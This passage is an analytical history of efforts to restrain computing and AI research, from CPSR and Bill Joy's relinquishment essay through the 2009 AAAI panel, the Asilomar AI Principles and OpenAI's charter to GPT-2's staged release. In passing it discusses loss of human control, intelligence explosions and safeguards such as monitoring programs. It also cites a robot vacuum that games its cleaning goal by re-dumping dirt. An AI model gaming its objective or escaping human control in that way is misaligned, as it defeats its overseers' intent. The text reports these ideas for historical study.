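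The pledge did not cover Strategic Computing, which most of the field welcomed. Finn and DuPont point out that its managers had experience of funding computer science and that its supporters hoped it would change research for generations. Even some of Ornstein's colleagues at Xerox were in favour. In *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, an introduction to his own articles from the time, Jacky, one of the programme's critics, accuses the computer scientists who defended it of "rationalizations, evasions, and misdirections". He also describes how central DARPA had been to launching American computer science, which helps explain why few people wanted to offend the agency.

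The objections had no visible effect on Strategic Computing, which ran for its full decade. The government spent $22 billion on the missile shield in eight years but never built it, and the signatures are only one of many possible reasons for that. After the Cold War, CPSR turned to online privacy and civil liberties. Its membership fell from 3,100 at the end of the 1980s to 1,800 in 1995, and Stanford Libraries' *Guide to the Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility Records M1633* dates its dissolution to May 2013.

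John McCarthy had a different idea of what computer professionals owed society. In his December 1984 note *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility*, he proposed an organisation that would find and promote ways for computers to improve people's lives (McCarthy, 1984). He suggested giving it the name CPSR was already using.

### Bill Joy and Ray Kurzweil on relinquishment, 2000

The next well-known call for restraint came from industry. Bill Joy was the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a computer company he had co-founded, and had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. In April 2000 the magazine *Wired* published his long essay on robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, argued that people should give up the most dangerous parts of all three. His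 reasoning went as follows:

1. Robots, engineered organisms and tiny machines could copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but one self-copying machine can become many.
2. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large facilities. The new technologies would need mainly knowledge, so a small group or one individual could cause mass destruction.
3. By 2030 computers would probably be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which he thought enough for robots as intelligent as people.
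4. Defences would not arrive in time, and might be as dangerous as the threats. An artificial immune system for the planet could turn on the living things it was meant to protect.
5. The only realistic choice left was relinquishment, which meant "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

Joy also feared a slower loss of control. He quoted a passage he had first read in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, in which people hand over one decision after another because the machines decide better, until society is so complicated that switching them off would amount to suicide. Joy was disturbed to learn that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. But Donald Michie had written something similar in *Nature* in 1973, about cities that depended on computer networks nobody understood.

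Unlike Weizenbaum, Joy considered how people might enforce relinquishment. He wanted inspections like those for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale, since companies everywhere would be using the technologies. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it, even if they suffered for it. He admitted that companies would resist revealing their secrets to inspectors and that people would lose some privacy.

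Joy's main precedent was the United States' decision to stop developing biological weapons without waiting for other countries, followed by the international convention of 1972. The example supports him less than he supposed, because the Soviet Union signed the convention and ran a huge secret weapons programme anyway, as Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Biological weapons also had no commercial market, while Joy expected the new technologies to be far more commercial than military.

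Kurzweil replied in October. He had introduced Joy to these dangers and often defended him against people who thought the technologies impossible. In *Promise + Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000) he objected only to the remedy, for four reasons:

- People with cancer and other diseases would lose treatments that the same research could produce.
- Nanotechnology was not a single project that someone could cancel. It was the result of miniaturisation in many industries at once.
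- In a competitive economy, giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations".
- A broad ban would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would have a monopoly on deadly expertise.

Kurzweil's third and fourth reasons are versions of the race argument. The fourth assumes that people could do the work in secret, which is more plausible for genetically altering a germ than for work that needs a large factory.

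Kurzweil accepted what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. One of his examples was a proposal by the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, that engineers should not build machines able to copy themselves in a natural environment. Another was a design in which each machine would have to fetch the instructions for copying itself from a secure central server, whose operators could refuse to send them. These rules resemble the biologists' list of 1974, because an engineer can tell whether a planned device breaks them. But Kurzweil's examples all came from nanotechnology. He named no comparable rule for AI, so an AI researcher could not tell from his compromise which experiment to leave out.

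Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, doubted that anyone could judge in advance which technologies to forgo. In excerpts reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he asks whether cars have been good or bad for society on balance. He argues that if people cannot settle that question about an old invention, they cannot settle it in advance for new ones. His objection is strongest against attempts to weigh a technology's total effect. But Joy was worried about extinction, and people can decide that a serious chance of killing everyone is unacceptable without settling an invention's overall value.

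Joy wrote that he would be morally obliged to stop his own work if he came to believe that more reliable software made the world more dangerous, and that he could "now imagine such a day may come."

### Yudkowsky on strategies that need everyone, 2008

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, agreed with Joy that AI might destroy humanity but not that relinquishment could prevent it. Yudkowsky (2008) set out why in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a volume edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008). He divided proposals for reducing a risk into three kinds according to how many people have to cooperate:

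- **Unanimous:** the plan fails if even one person or small group does not go along with it.
- **Majoritarian:** the plan works if most people go along with it, as with a law that a few people break.
- **Local:** one group with enough talent and money can carry out the plan by itself.

Yudkowsky thought that halting or relinquishing a technology usually requires unanimity, which he considered impossible. He thought slowing one down requires only a majority, but still called it difficult. Earlier versions of the race argument had mostly treated stopping and slowing as equally futile. He advised people to ask how much they could realistically speed up or slow down each technology, and which they wanted to arrive first.

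Whether a majority is enough depends on how much damage the exceptions can do. If well-designed machines could contain the occasional dangerous one, researchers could learn from one another's successes, and a law might penalise careless builders. If a single machine could destroy humanity whatever the others did, every project would have to go well. Yudkowsky compared this to dealing cards from a deck until the ace of clubs turns up. If each of a hundred independent projects has a 1 per cent chance of ending in disaster, the chance that all of them end safely is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

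Yudkowsky preferred a local strategy. He wanted some group to work out how to build what he called Friendly AI, meaning AI whose goals reliably remain good for people, and to build it before anyone else built a worse kind. The first such machine might then be powerful enough to prevent the rest from doing harm. This plan needs no agreement between rivals, but it requires one group to finish before the others and to get the design right on its first attempt. Yudkowsky said the technical challenge was of "extreme difficulty". He also relied on the assumption that a machine's intelligence could jump sharply, which he said was his opinion and not the result of a precise calculation.

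His case against relinquishment is strongest if almost anyone could eventually build the dangerous machine, as Fredkin had expected. If only a few organisations can afford to build it, a unanimous agreement needs only their consent and perhaps that of their governments. Such an agreement may still be hard to get, but it is possible in principle. The chapter's three categories do not distinguish between a hundred potential defectors and a hundred million.

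Yudkowsky complained that AI researchers in 2007 did not notice the lack of work on making advanced AI safe. He had searched the technical literature for such work and found mainly short, unconnected papers whose only common reference was Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. He acknowledged one exception, the field's leading textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which discussed Good's intelligence explosion and called for research.

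### The AAAI panel and its task

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) took up the subject the following year. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, appointed a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Horvitz told The New York Times (*Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, 2009) that computer scientists would have to make some kind of statement sooner or later, citing "the rising voice of the technorati" and people who were very concerned about intelligent machines. He compared some of the new ideas to the Rapture, the belief of some Christians that God will carry the faithful up to heaven.

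Under its terms of reference, which AAAI still publishes, the panel was to consider when AI might reach or surpass human abilities and what disruption that might cause. It was to review and respond to concerns about losing control of machines, and to report on "the myths and potential realities" behind people's anxieties. From the beginning, its task also included considering the value of guidelines for research and of policies that might constrain how autonomous systems behave.

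The panel's twenty-five members included Horvitz and Selman, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun of Stanford, Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University, Barbara Grosz of Harvard, and Margaret Boden, the British scholar whose later account of the Serbelloni meeting Powell disputes. Nearly all were leading AI researchers, so the panel had the technical knowledge to judge the field's progress. But it included none of the people best known for raising the alarm, such as Joy and Yudkowsky. Michie's group in 1972 also had few outsiders.

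The members talked by email and telephone for several months and met at Asilomar on 21 and 22 February 2009. Horvitz and Selman chose the place partly because it was pleasant and partly because biologists had met there in 1975. They presented some of the discussions at an international AI conference on 15 July (listed in IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures*) and published an interim report in August.

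The interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), summarises the work of three groups:

| Group and chair | Subjects | Further work suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Pace, concerns and control (David McAllester) | Intelligence explosion; the "singularity"; loss of control | Ways to verify how complex systems behave; a clearer definition of an intelligence explosion; reassuring the public |
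| Shorter-term challenges (Milind Tambe) | Privacy; cooperation between people and machines; criminal uses | Tools that protect privacy; machines that explain their reasoning; research on computer security |
| Ethical and legal issues (David Waltz) | Liability; medical and military decisions; machines that appear to have feelings | Research with ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars |

### The panel's findings

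The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had popularised the term "singularity" for the moment when machines more intelligent than people would change the world beyond recognition. Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" on the panel about this idea, about an intelligence explosion, and about people losing control of intelligent systems on a large scale. The chairs complained that the public, novelists and futurists dwelt on radical outcomes and overlooked the ordinary opportunities and problems of AI.

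The panel's members still agreed that it would be useful to research better ways of understanding and verifying what complex systems might do. Some also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" more precisely and describe the forms it could take, to help people judge how likely it was and what risks it would bring.

The group on control also recommended telling people outside the field that the radical outcomes were unlikely, and "sharing the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists". These recommendations are compatible, because someone can think an event improbable and still want to study it. But the chairs gave no probability or date, and they were proposing to reassure the public about something that some of their own members thought the field had not yet defined properly.

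They were more willing to prepare for crime. The shorter-term group imagined malicious software that would study a person for a long time and then secretly carry out a sophisticated and costly attack. The chairs knew of no such case, but they wanted research on defences "in advance of evidence" that criminals were trying it, so they did not think researchers should always wait for proof. They could see how the software of 2009 might lead to automated fraud, but apparently not how it might lead to an uncontrollable machine.

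The third group discussed programs that express emotions they do not have. Horvitz had recently built one that asked patients about their symptoms in a spoken conversation. When a mother said that her child had diarrhoea, the face on the screen said it was sorry to hear that. Horvitz told The New York Times that a doctor had praised the idea and had told him, "I have no time for that." Weizenbaum had used the word "obscene" for projects to replace human understanding with a computer. The panel treated the matter as needing more research.

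### Whether the panel considered limits on research

The New York Times reported that computer scientists were debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. Horvitz told the newspaper that the panel was looking for ways to guide research away from catastrophe, possibly by doing some of it in a high-security laboratory. This would have been a form of physical containment, as in the biologists' rules of 1975.

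The interim report does not include this idea or any other limit on research, though the members very probably discussed limits, given what Horvitz told the newspaper. It also proposes no guidelines for researchers, although the terms of reference had raised them. The original name of McAllester's group included the word "Guidelines", but the report's heading for the group leaves it out.

The chairs saw no parallel with the biologists' position, because the biologists had been responding to a sudden advance and a moratorium was already in force. Horvitz and Selman wrote that AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and that researchers openly called its pace somewhat disappointing. Some panellists thought the sense of urgency came from non-experts, and mentioned a book and a forthcoming film, both titled *The Singularity Is Near*.

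This is a milder form of McCarthy's 1973 argument for deferral. It was a fair reason not to declare a moratorium in 2009, when nobody could have named the experiments to stop. As in 1973, it was a weaker reason not to agree on guidelines or warning signs.

Paul Berg, who had organised the 1975 meeting, advised AI researchers to involve the public early. He told The New York Times that people had waited too long over genetically modified food, and the two sides had become entrenched and now talked past each other. The AAAI meeting changed the mind of at least one participant, Mitchell, who said he had arrived very optimistic and left wanting to speak out more, especially about the vast amounts of personal data that companies and others were collecting.

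### The missing final report and the missing reasons

Horvitz and Selman wrote in August 2009 that the panel had not yet issued its final report, and journalists expected one that year. It seems never to have appeared. When a book on the singularity reprinted the chairs' report three years later, the chapter was still titled *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012). AAAI's page on the panel links to the chairs' report, the slides from the July briefing and the newspaper article, but to nothing later.

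The main thing missing was the explanation for the panel's scepticism. The chairs had promised to share a rationale but had not given one. People who worried about advanced AI noticed this, and one of them emailed McAllester to ask about progress. He replied that many people had supported the wording in the report, but that he personally thought nobody should dismiss the possibility of an "AI chain reaction" in the next few decades. "I am trying my very hardest to make it happen," he added.

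McAllester had chaired the group that reported the "overall" scepticism, yet he thought an intelligence explosion possible within decades and wanted to cause one. There was therefore more serious disagreement than the word "overall" suggests. Horvitz was not firmly sceptical either. In a radio interview he doubted that a program like his virtual receptionist could lead to something that takes over the world, comparing this to a kite evolving into a jumbo jet. But when the interviewer asked whether he therefore found the singularity ridiculous, he said no, and that he had "mixed feelings".

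Other researchers sometimes gave reasons for being unconcerned. Alon Halevy, a computer scientist at the University of Washington who was not on the panel, said that just building a reasonably intelligent system was an enormous challenge, and he thought that making it friendly would be relatively easy. But the difficulty of building a machine is no evidence that controlling it will be easy, and Wiener had thought that control would get harder as machines became more capable.

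### The change of opinion by 2014

Selman later recalled in slides for a talk, *Intelligence Explosion* (Selman), that researchers in 2009 generally felt the field needed careful study but saw "no high urgency for immediate action". The warnings had come from outside AI and seemed alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of researchers felt differently because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically.

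Selman thought the main reason was that machines were starting to see and hear. For fifty years, researchers had developed methods for planning and reasoning on the assumption that something else would supply the machine with information about its surroundings. Once perception worked, they could connect it to these methods. The improvement came from deep learning, which trains large neural networks, made of simple units, on a great deal of data. Its core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but needed computers several orders of magnitude more powerful than those available then. Selman noted that nobody had predicted this, and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks.

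The panel had been reassured by the field's slow and steady progress, but within five years an old method that many experts had given up on made that progress much faster. Anyone who recommends waiting needs to know how much time there is, and the speedup shows that the leading researchers of 2009 could not reliably tell. It does not prove that the panel was wrong about an intelligence explosion.

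The people invited to speak changed as well. In August 2013 the international conference where Horvitz and Selman had held their briefing included a session called "The Future of AI: What If We Succeed?". Stuart Russell chaired it, and the speakers included Thrun and Anders Sandberg, a fellow of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to humanity's survival. Bryson (2013), who also spoke, recalled in *IJCAI 2013 Panel* that the discussion was "intense but cordial".

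Although concern had grown, Selman wrote that there was no consensus about what to do, and that AI was harder to restrict than recombinant DNA. The biologists' experiments had posed immediate risks, and containing the experiments and banning some of them had dealt with much of the danger. He thought AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but that the underlying technologies would be much harder to restrict, since face recognition already existed and self-driving cars needed autonomous control.

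Selman is right that a ban on face recognition or autonomous control would also block much harmless work. But he compared a ban on one weapon with bans on whole technologies, and the biologists' 1974 list fell between the two in scope. He preferred safeguards, such as provable limits on a system's behaviour or a separate AI program to monitor it, and described these as "interesting research opportunities for the community".

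### The One Hundred Year Study

The panel's most lasting result was a programme at Stanford University to follow its questions for a century. In *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Horvitz explained that he wanted the programme because the 2009 study had raised too many questions to settle in one meeting. He proposed it to Stanford early in 2014, and the university accepted in June. Grosz, who had served on the AAAI panel, chaired the new study's standing committee and traced its roots to "the AAAI Asilomar Study" in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*.

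The standing committee would appoint a new panel every five years to spend a year assessing AI and its effects, and Stanford would keep the reports in a public archive. Horvitz had founded the kind of permanent body that Good had called for in 1970.

Its list of subjects included the loss of control of AI systems. Horvitz asked whether this was possible, how it might happen and what people could do to make it less likely. He did not repeat the panel's statement that the radical outcomes were unlikely, though he did write that anxieties needed attention "even if they are unwarranted". He added that studies might reduce these anxieties by showing that a feared outcome was infeasible or by suggesting precautions.

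He did not list a pause among the precautions. In his memo he treated a slowdown as a danger, wondering whether premature or mistaken anxiety might lead to the "slow down or shutdown of important AI research". He also expected that delays in putting useful AI to work, in hospitals for example, would probably continue to do more harm than the problems some people feared. Leaving medical programs unused when they could save lives does real harm. But most of the delays he described were in using existing technology, and a pause in developing more capable systems need not prolong them.

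The study had no authority over anyone's research, and its five-year schedule suited a field that changed gradually, as the panel had believed AI did. A committee that reported in 2009 would have reported next in 2014, after the change Selman described.

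## Principles and publication rules, 2015–2020

Within a year of the founding of Stanford's hundred-year study, many of the best-known AI researchers had signed a letter asking for work on keeping AI systems under control. Over the next five years, researchers agreed on principles for the field and a few organisations tried rules on competition and publication, but none of these measures required anyone to stop an experiment.

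### The Puerto Rico meeting and the 2015 letter

From 2 to 5 January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a charity founded the year before, brought AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers together in San Juan, Puerto Rico. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers kept journalists out so that people could speak candidly. Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had chaired the AAAI panel, were on the organising committee, as were Stuart Russell and the three founders of DeepMind, Google's AI company in London.

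Unlike the AAAI panel, the meeting included the people best known for warning about AI. Selman spoke in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" with the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the entrepreneurs Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Vernor Vinge were on the discussion panel.

A week later, on 11 January, the institute released an open letter, which Galef (2015) announced in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. The signers recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." They did not ask anyone to stop or slow down. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) records 11,251 signatures. The signers include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three pioneers of deep learning, and the president of AAAI.

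A longer document went with the letter. In it, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, divided the technical work into four problems:

- **Verification:** proving that a system meets its formal requirements.
- **Validity:** making sure that a system which meets its requirements does not also do something unwanted.
- **Security:** preventing outsiders from manipulating the system.
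- **Control:** letting people correct the system after it has started to operate.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" illustrates a failure of validity with a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. The robot can follow this instruction by emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt again and again. Wiener's bottle factory posed the same problem, which had become a respectable research topic by 2015.

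Russell and colleagues also answered people who thought human-level machines were too far off to matter. They wrote that few researchers would say with great confidence that the chance of building them in the foreseeable future was negligible. Experts had been badly wrong before. Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. They argued that a non-negligible probability was enough to justify a modest investment in safety research, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance.

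This broke with McCarthy's deferral argument, because the signers of 2015 believed there was useful work to do at once. But the insurance comparison justifies a precaution only if its burden is less than the possible loss multiplied by the reduction in the chance of that loss. Musk's gift of $10 million for safety research, which the Future of Life Institute's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015) reported, was a small burden by this standard. A pause would have been a much larger one, so it would have had to prevent far more harm to pass the same test. The letter did not address whether a pause would pass, so people who disagreed about that could all sign.

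The signers also described a "virtuous cycle" in which even small improvements in AI were worth large sums and attracted more investment. Some of them ran the laboratories that were investing. They meant the cycle as good news, but it also raised the financial cost of any future halt.

Concern about safety continued to spread. In autumn 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at the two leading machine learning conferences, only 17 per cent of those contacted (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Of the respondents, 68 per cent wanted the field to give AI safety a higher priority, compared with 47 per cent in a similar 2016 survey. Some of the rise may come from a change in how AI safety was defined. The 2016 survey excluded work aimed mainly at making systems more capable, while the later one included any work that made them more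 robust or trustworthy.

Thirty-one per cent of the same researchers said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation decided to build lethal autonomous weapons. Employee protest had recently succeeded at Google. In 2018 some 3,000 employees signed a petition against Project Maven, in which the company was analysing images for the Pentagon, and Google did not renew the contract. Like the scientists who boycotted Star Wars, the employees objected to a particular customer and use, and Google's other AI research continued.

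### The Asilomar AI Principles, 2017

In January 2017 the institute held a second conference, this time at Asilomar. IIIM, an Icelandic research institute whose director attended, gives the number of participants as 150. The organisers wanted to find out whether the field had a shared view of how to manage AI, and the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how they went about it:

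1. They compiled a long list of opinions from published reports on AI and condensed it into draft principles.
2. They surveyed the participants before the conference and revised the list heavily.
3. Small groups at Asilomar discussed the drafts, added new principles and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same one.
4. The organisers surveyed all the participants on every version and kept only the principles that at least 90 per cent supported.

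Twenty-three principles passed. If all 150 people answered, any sixteen could block a principle by withholding support. Such a high threshold favours statements that nobody has much reason to oppose, so a proposal to stop some line of research would have had little chance.

Four of the principles bear most directly on restraint. Their full text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017).

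| Principle | What a signer supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 5, Race Avoidance | Teams should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards" | Which standards, and whether anyone should slow down |
| 19, Capability Caution | People should avoid strong assumptions about upper limits on what AI will be able to do | Whether to limit what AI can do |
| 22, Recursive Self-Improvement | Systems that could rapidly improve or copy themselves need "strict safety and control measures" | What the measures are, and who checks them |
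| 23, Common Good | Developers should build superintelligence only for widely shared ethical ideals and the benefit of all humanity | Who decides whether a project qualifies |

Despite its name, Capability Caution concerns what people believe about AI and would not prevent anyone from building a more capable system. One signer, the University of Washington computer scientist Dan Weld, agreed with it as a scientist but was uneasy because he thought it implied that superhuman AI might arrive very soon. He regarded that idea as a distraction from job losses and from terrorists using AI.

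The principle on self-improvement allows people to build the kind of machine Good described in 1965, provided they take precautions. The last principle is the most demanding, because the word "only" makes it a condition. Taken literally, it would require a signer to oppose a project that served one company or country. But almost any developer can say that its work will benefit humanity, and the participants appointed no one to judge such claims.

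Nobody could enforce the principles, and signatories gave up nothing by signing. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended, called the meeting a standard-setting exercise "in a field that has no cohesive identity" (quoted in Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse*). Hibbard (2017), though sympathetic, argued in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency* that the principles were too weak because they required explanations only for harm and for judicial decisions, even though advanced AI would do many things too subtle for people to notice.

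The principles became well known. More than 5,700 people signed them, and California's legislature supported them in a resolution, which AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023) summarises. Other groups have borrowed the name. In April 2026, more than a hundred experts met at Asilomar to discuss AI in nuclear and biological security. The organisers adopted a new set of principles, which Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) published as *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*.

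### Whether the process copied the faults of 1975

Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, argue that the institute took over the worst features of the biologists' conference. They make three main charges:

- The conference promoted longtermism, which they describe as a belief system focused on protecting people in the distant future from catastrophe. It thereby drew attention away from harm that automated systems were already doing, such as entrenching racism and extending surveillance.
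- The public could read the results but had no part in setting the agenda. Leading critics of the industry, such as Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, were absent.
- People with a financial interest in AI wrote the principles that were supposed to guide it.

Blue and Hogan can cite Paul Berg himself for the third charge. In 2008 he wrote that scientists from publicly funded institutions should work with the public on regulation as early as possible, because once company scientists dominate the research, "it will simply be too late."

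The first charge is the weakest, because only five of the 23 principles are listed under longer-term issues. Thirteen concern ethics and values, including privacy, liberty, shared prosperity and the use of AI in court. Weld's comment also shows that a signer could reject the long-term worries. And someone who thinks AI might kill everyone within a few decades is worried about people who are alive now, whatever they believe about the distant future.

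There was also a practical reason to include industry. Companies were doing much of the leading research by 2017, so without them the participants would have been writing principles for people who had not agreed to anything. But that does not explain why the critics were missing, and Blue and Hogan are right on that point. A small group of invited participants voted on what would benefit "all of humanity". Anyone could sign afterwards, but the text was already final.

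The comparison with 1975 also leads to a criticism that Blue and Hogan emphasize less. The AI researchers met at the same conference centre as the biologists and, like them, relied on experts. But unlike the biologists, they had not stopped any experiments beforehand, and no funder enforced their principles afterwards.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing, 2018

OpenAI, an AI laboratory that Musk had co-founded in 2015, made a more definite commitment in its new charter, which set out how it would pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web reported on the charter on 10 April 2018 in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines*.

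In the charter, OpenAI expressed concern that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for adequate precautions. It therefore promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

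This was a conditional commitment and a direct answer to the race argument. A laboratory that is slightly ahead may skip safety tests because it fears that a rival will overtake it. A rival's promise to help instead of competing allows the leader to take its time, but only if the leader believes the promise.

There were several reasons not to rely on the promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that was close to building AGI. OpenAI itself would decide whether the rival was safety-conscious enough, and two laboratories racing each other are each likely to think themselves the more careful. It would also have to forecast the rival's progress two years ahead from whatever the rival chose to reveal, and the leading researchers of 2009 had failed to foresee how fast their field would move by 2014. The charter also gave OpenAI a reason to keep racing until the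 promise took effect, because it said that policy work alone was not enough and that OpenAI had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities".

Even if OpenAI kept the promise, the research would continue. Its staff would join the leading project and might help it finish sooner. The promise reduces the danger from competition, but a careful project could still fail to control what it builds.

The charter was not a contract with any rival, so a laboratory that thought it qualified could only ask OpenAI to honour the clause. The directors of OpenAI's non-profit were best placed to enforce it. When OpenAI created a company in 2019 to raise money from investors, it wrote that the company's primary legal duty was to advance the charter's aims and that the non-profit's board controlled the company. OpenAI later cited the clause in *Planning for AGI and beyond* as one way it had tried to align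 its incentives with a good outcome.

OpenAI has not yet stepped aside for anyone, so its promise to do so has not required it to give anything up. The clause survived the company's restructuring in 2025, but on 26 April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive published a new statement of its guiding principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) treated this as a rewriting of the 2018 aims. According to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*, the new text does not mention stepping aside and implies that OpenAI will put being competitive first if necessary. In June, OpenAI (2026) said these new principles guide its work.

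The charter was still on OpenAI's website that month, so the company had not withdrawn its promise. However, a rival would have been unwise to rely on it.

### The staged release of GPT-2, 2019

OpenAI had also predicted in the charter that safety concerns would lead it to publish less. It acted on this ten months later, on 14 February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. The model could continue a passage in a convincing style for a page or more, although it sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

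OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that the company would not release its full language model, the training code or the data. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse and spam. It published a technical paper and a much smaller model, and later released larger ones in stages.

| 2019 | Parameters in the model released |
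|---|---|
| February | 124 million (first given as 117 million) |
| May | 355 million (first given as 345 million) |
| August | 774 million (first given as 762 million) |
| November | 1.5 billion, the full model |

OpenAI knew that others could build the same thing. It argued that few organisations could do so at first, and that the delay would give researchers time to discuss the consequences. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure whether it was the right one.

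The field was divided. *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) recounts that Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher, suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a disingenuous way of creating hype. EFF, an American digital rights group, left open whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but criticised it for hinting at dangers without enough evidence. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in The Gradient, supported withholding it, arguing that social media was more important than ever as a source of truth and that fake media was easier than ever to make.

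Part of the disagreement was about whether publication helps defenders more than attackers. Security researchers often publish software flaws so that the software's makers can repair them, and some critics of OpenAI applied the same reasoning to AI research. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) names Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, as one of these critics, but warns against assuming that publishing AI research also favours defenders. A company can fix a faulty program with an update, but there is no similar way to stop people from believing false articles.

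Lipton was partly right that withholding GPT-2 was futile. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated it, and Nvidia had trained a similar model more than five times as large. Two master's students at Brown University published their own version. But several developers also held back. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reports that the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington kept the large versions of their model private, and that the start-up AI21 Labs released only a small one. OpenAI concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible". One difficulty was that it was often unclear whom to contact at another organisation about a model that neither side had published.

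During the delay, researchers also gathered evidence about how GPT-2 could be misused and detected. In one test by researchers at Cornell University, 72 per cent of readers found articles written with GPT-2 credible, compared with 83 per cent for real ones from *The New York Times*. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI built a program that recognised GPT-2's writing about 95 per cent of the time, but judged it too unreliable to use alone. If 100 of 10,000 articles were machine-written and the program also wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the human-written ones, it would flag 95 machine-written articles and 495 human-written ones. About five out of six flags would be wrong.

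These findings gave reasons for caution, but in November OpenAI released the full model. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reports that the company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse" and that readers found the full model's output only slightly more credible than that of the previous size, scoring it 6.91 out of 10 against 6.72. This was a sensible reason to release the full model. But if each model is only a little more persuasive than the one before, the same reasoning can justify every release, even if the last model is far more persuasive than the first.

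The lack of misuse does not show whether the delay was worthwhile, because the delay might have given people time to prepare, or the model might never have been very dangerous. The downsides were modest. Most outside researchers could not study the full model for nine months, and OpenAI lost some goodwill, but its own research did not slow down. OpenAI had written that nobody could control this kind of research without slowing AI progress as a whole, which it did not propose to do.

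Only OpenAI could enforce the rule, by keeping its files secret, and such files can easily leak. When Stability AI tried a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, someone leaked the model 12 days after the public first got access through a hosted service, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Other developers rejected the approach altogether. EleutherAI, a group of researchers, argued in *Why Release a Large Language Model* that openly releasing a model like GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor, would do more good than harm because more people could then do safety research on it.

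OpenAI never released GPT-3 in full. It kept the model on its own computers and sold access, and in 2026 it still does this with its leading models. This lets the company watch for misuse and cut off users, which it could not do with GPT-2 after releasing the full model in November 2019. It also protects the company's income, so outsiders can no longer easily tell how much of the secrecy is for safety.

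### The NeurIPS impact statements, 2020

In 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest in machine learning, required everyone who submitted a paper to include a statement on the broader impact of their work, including possible harm to society. Reviewers could also refer a paper to ethics advisers.

In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, 59 per cent of researchers agreed that institutions should discuss the ethics of publishing a piece of work beforehand. Researchers were also less committed to complete openness than the dispute over GPT-2 might suggest. While 84 per cent thought that authors must always share a general description of their methods, only 22 per cent thought they must always share the trained model.

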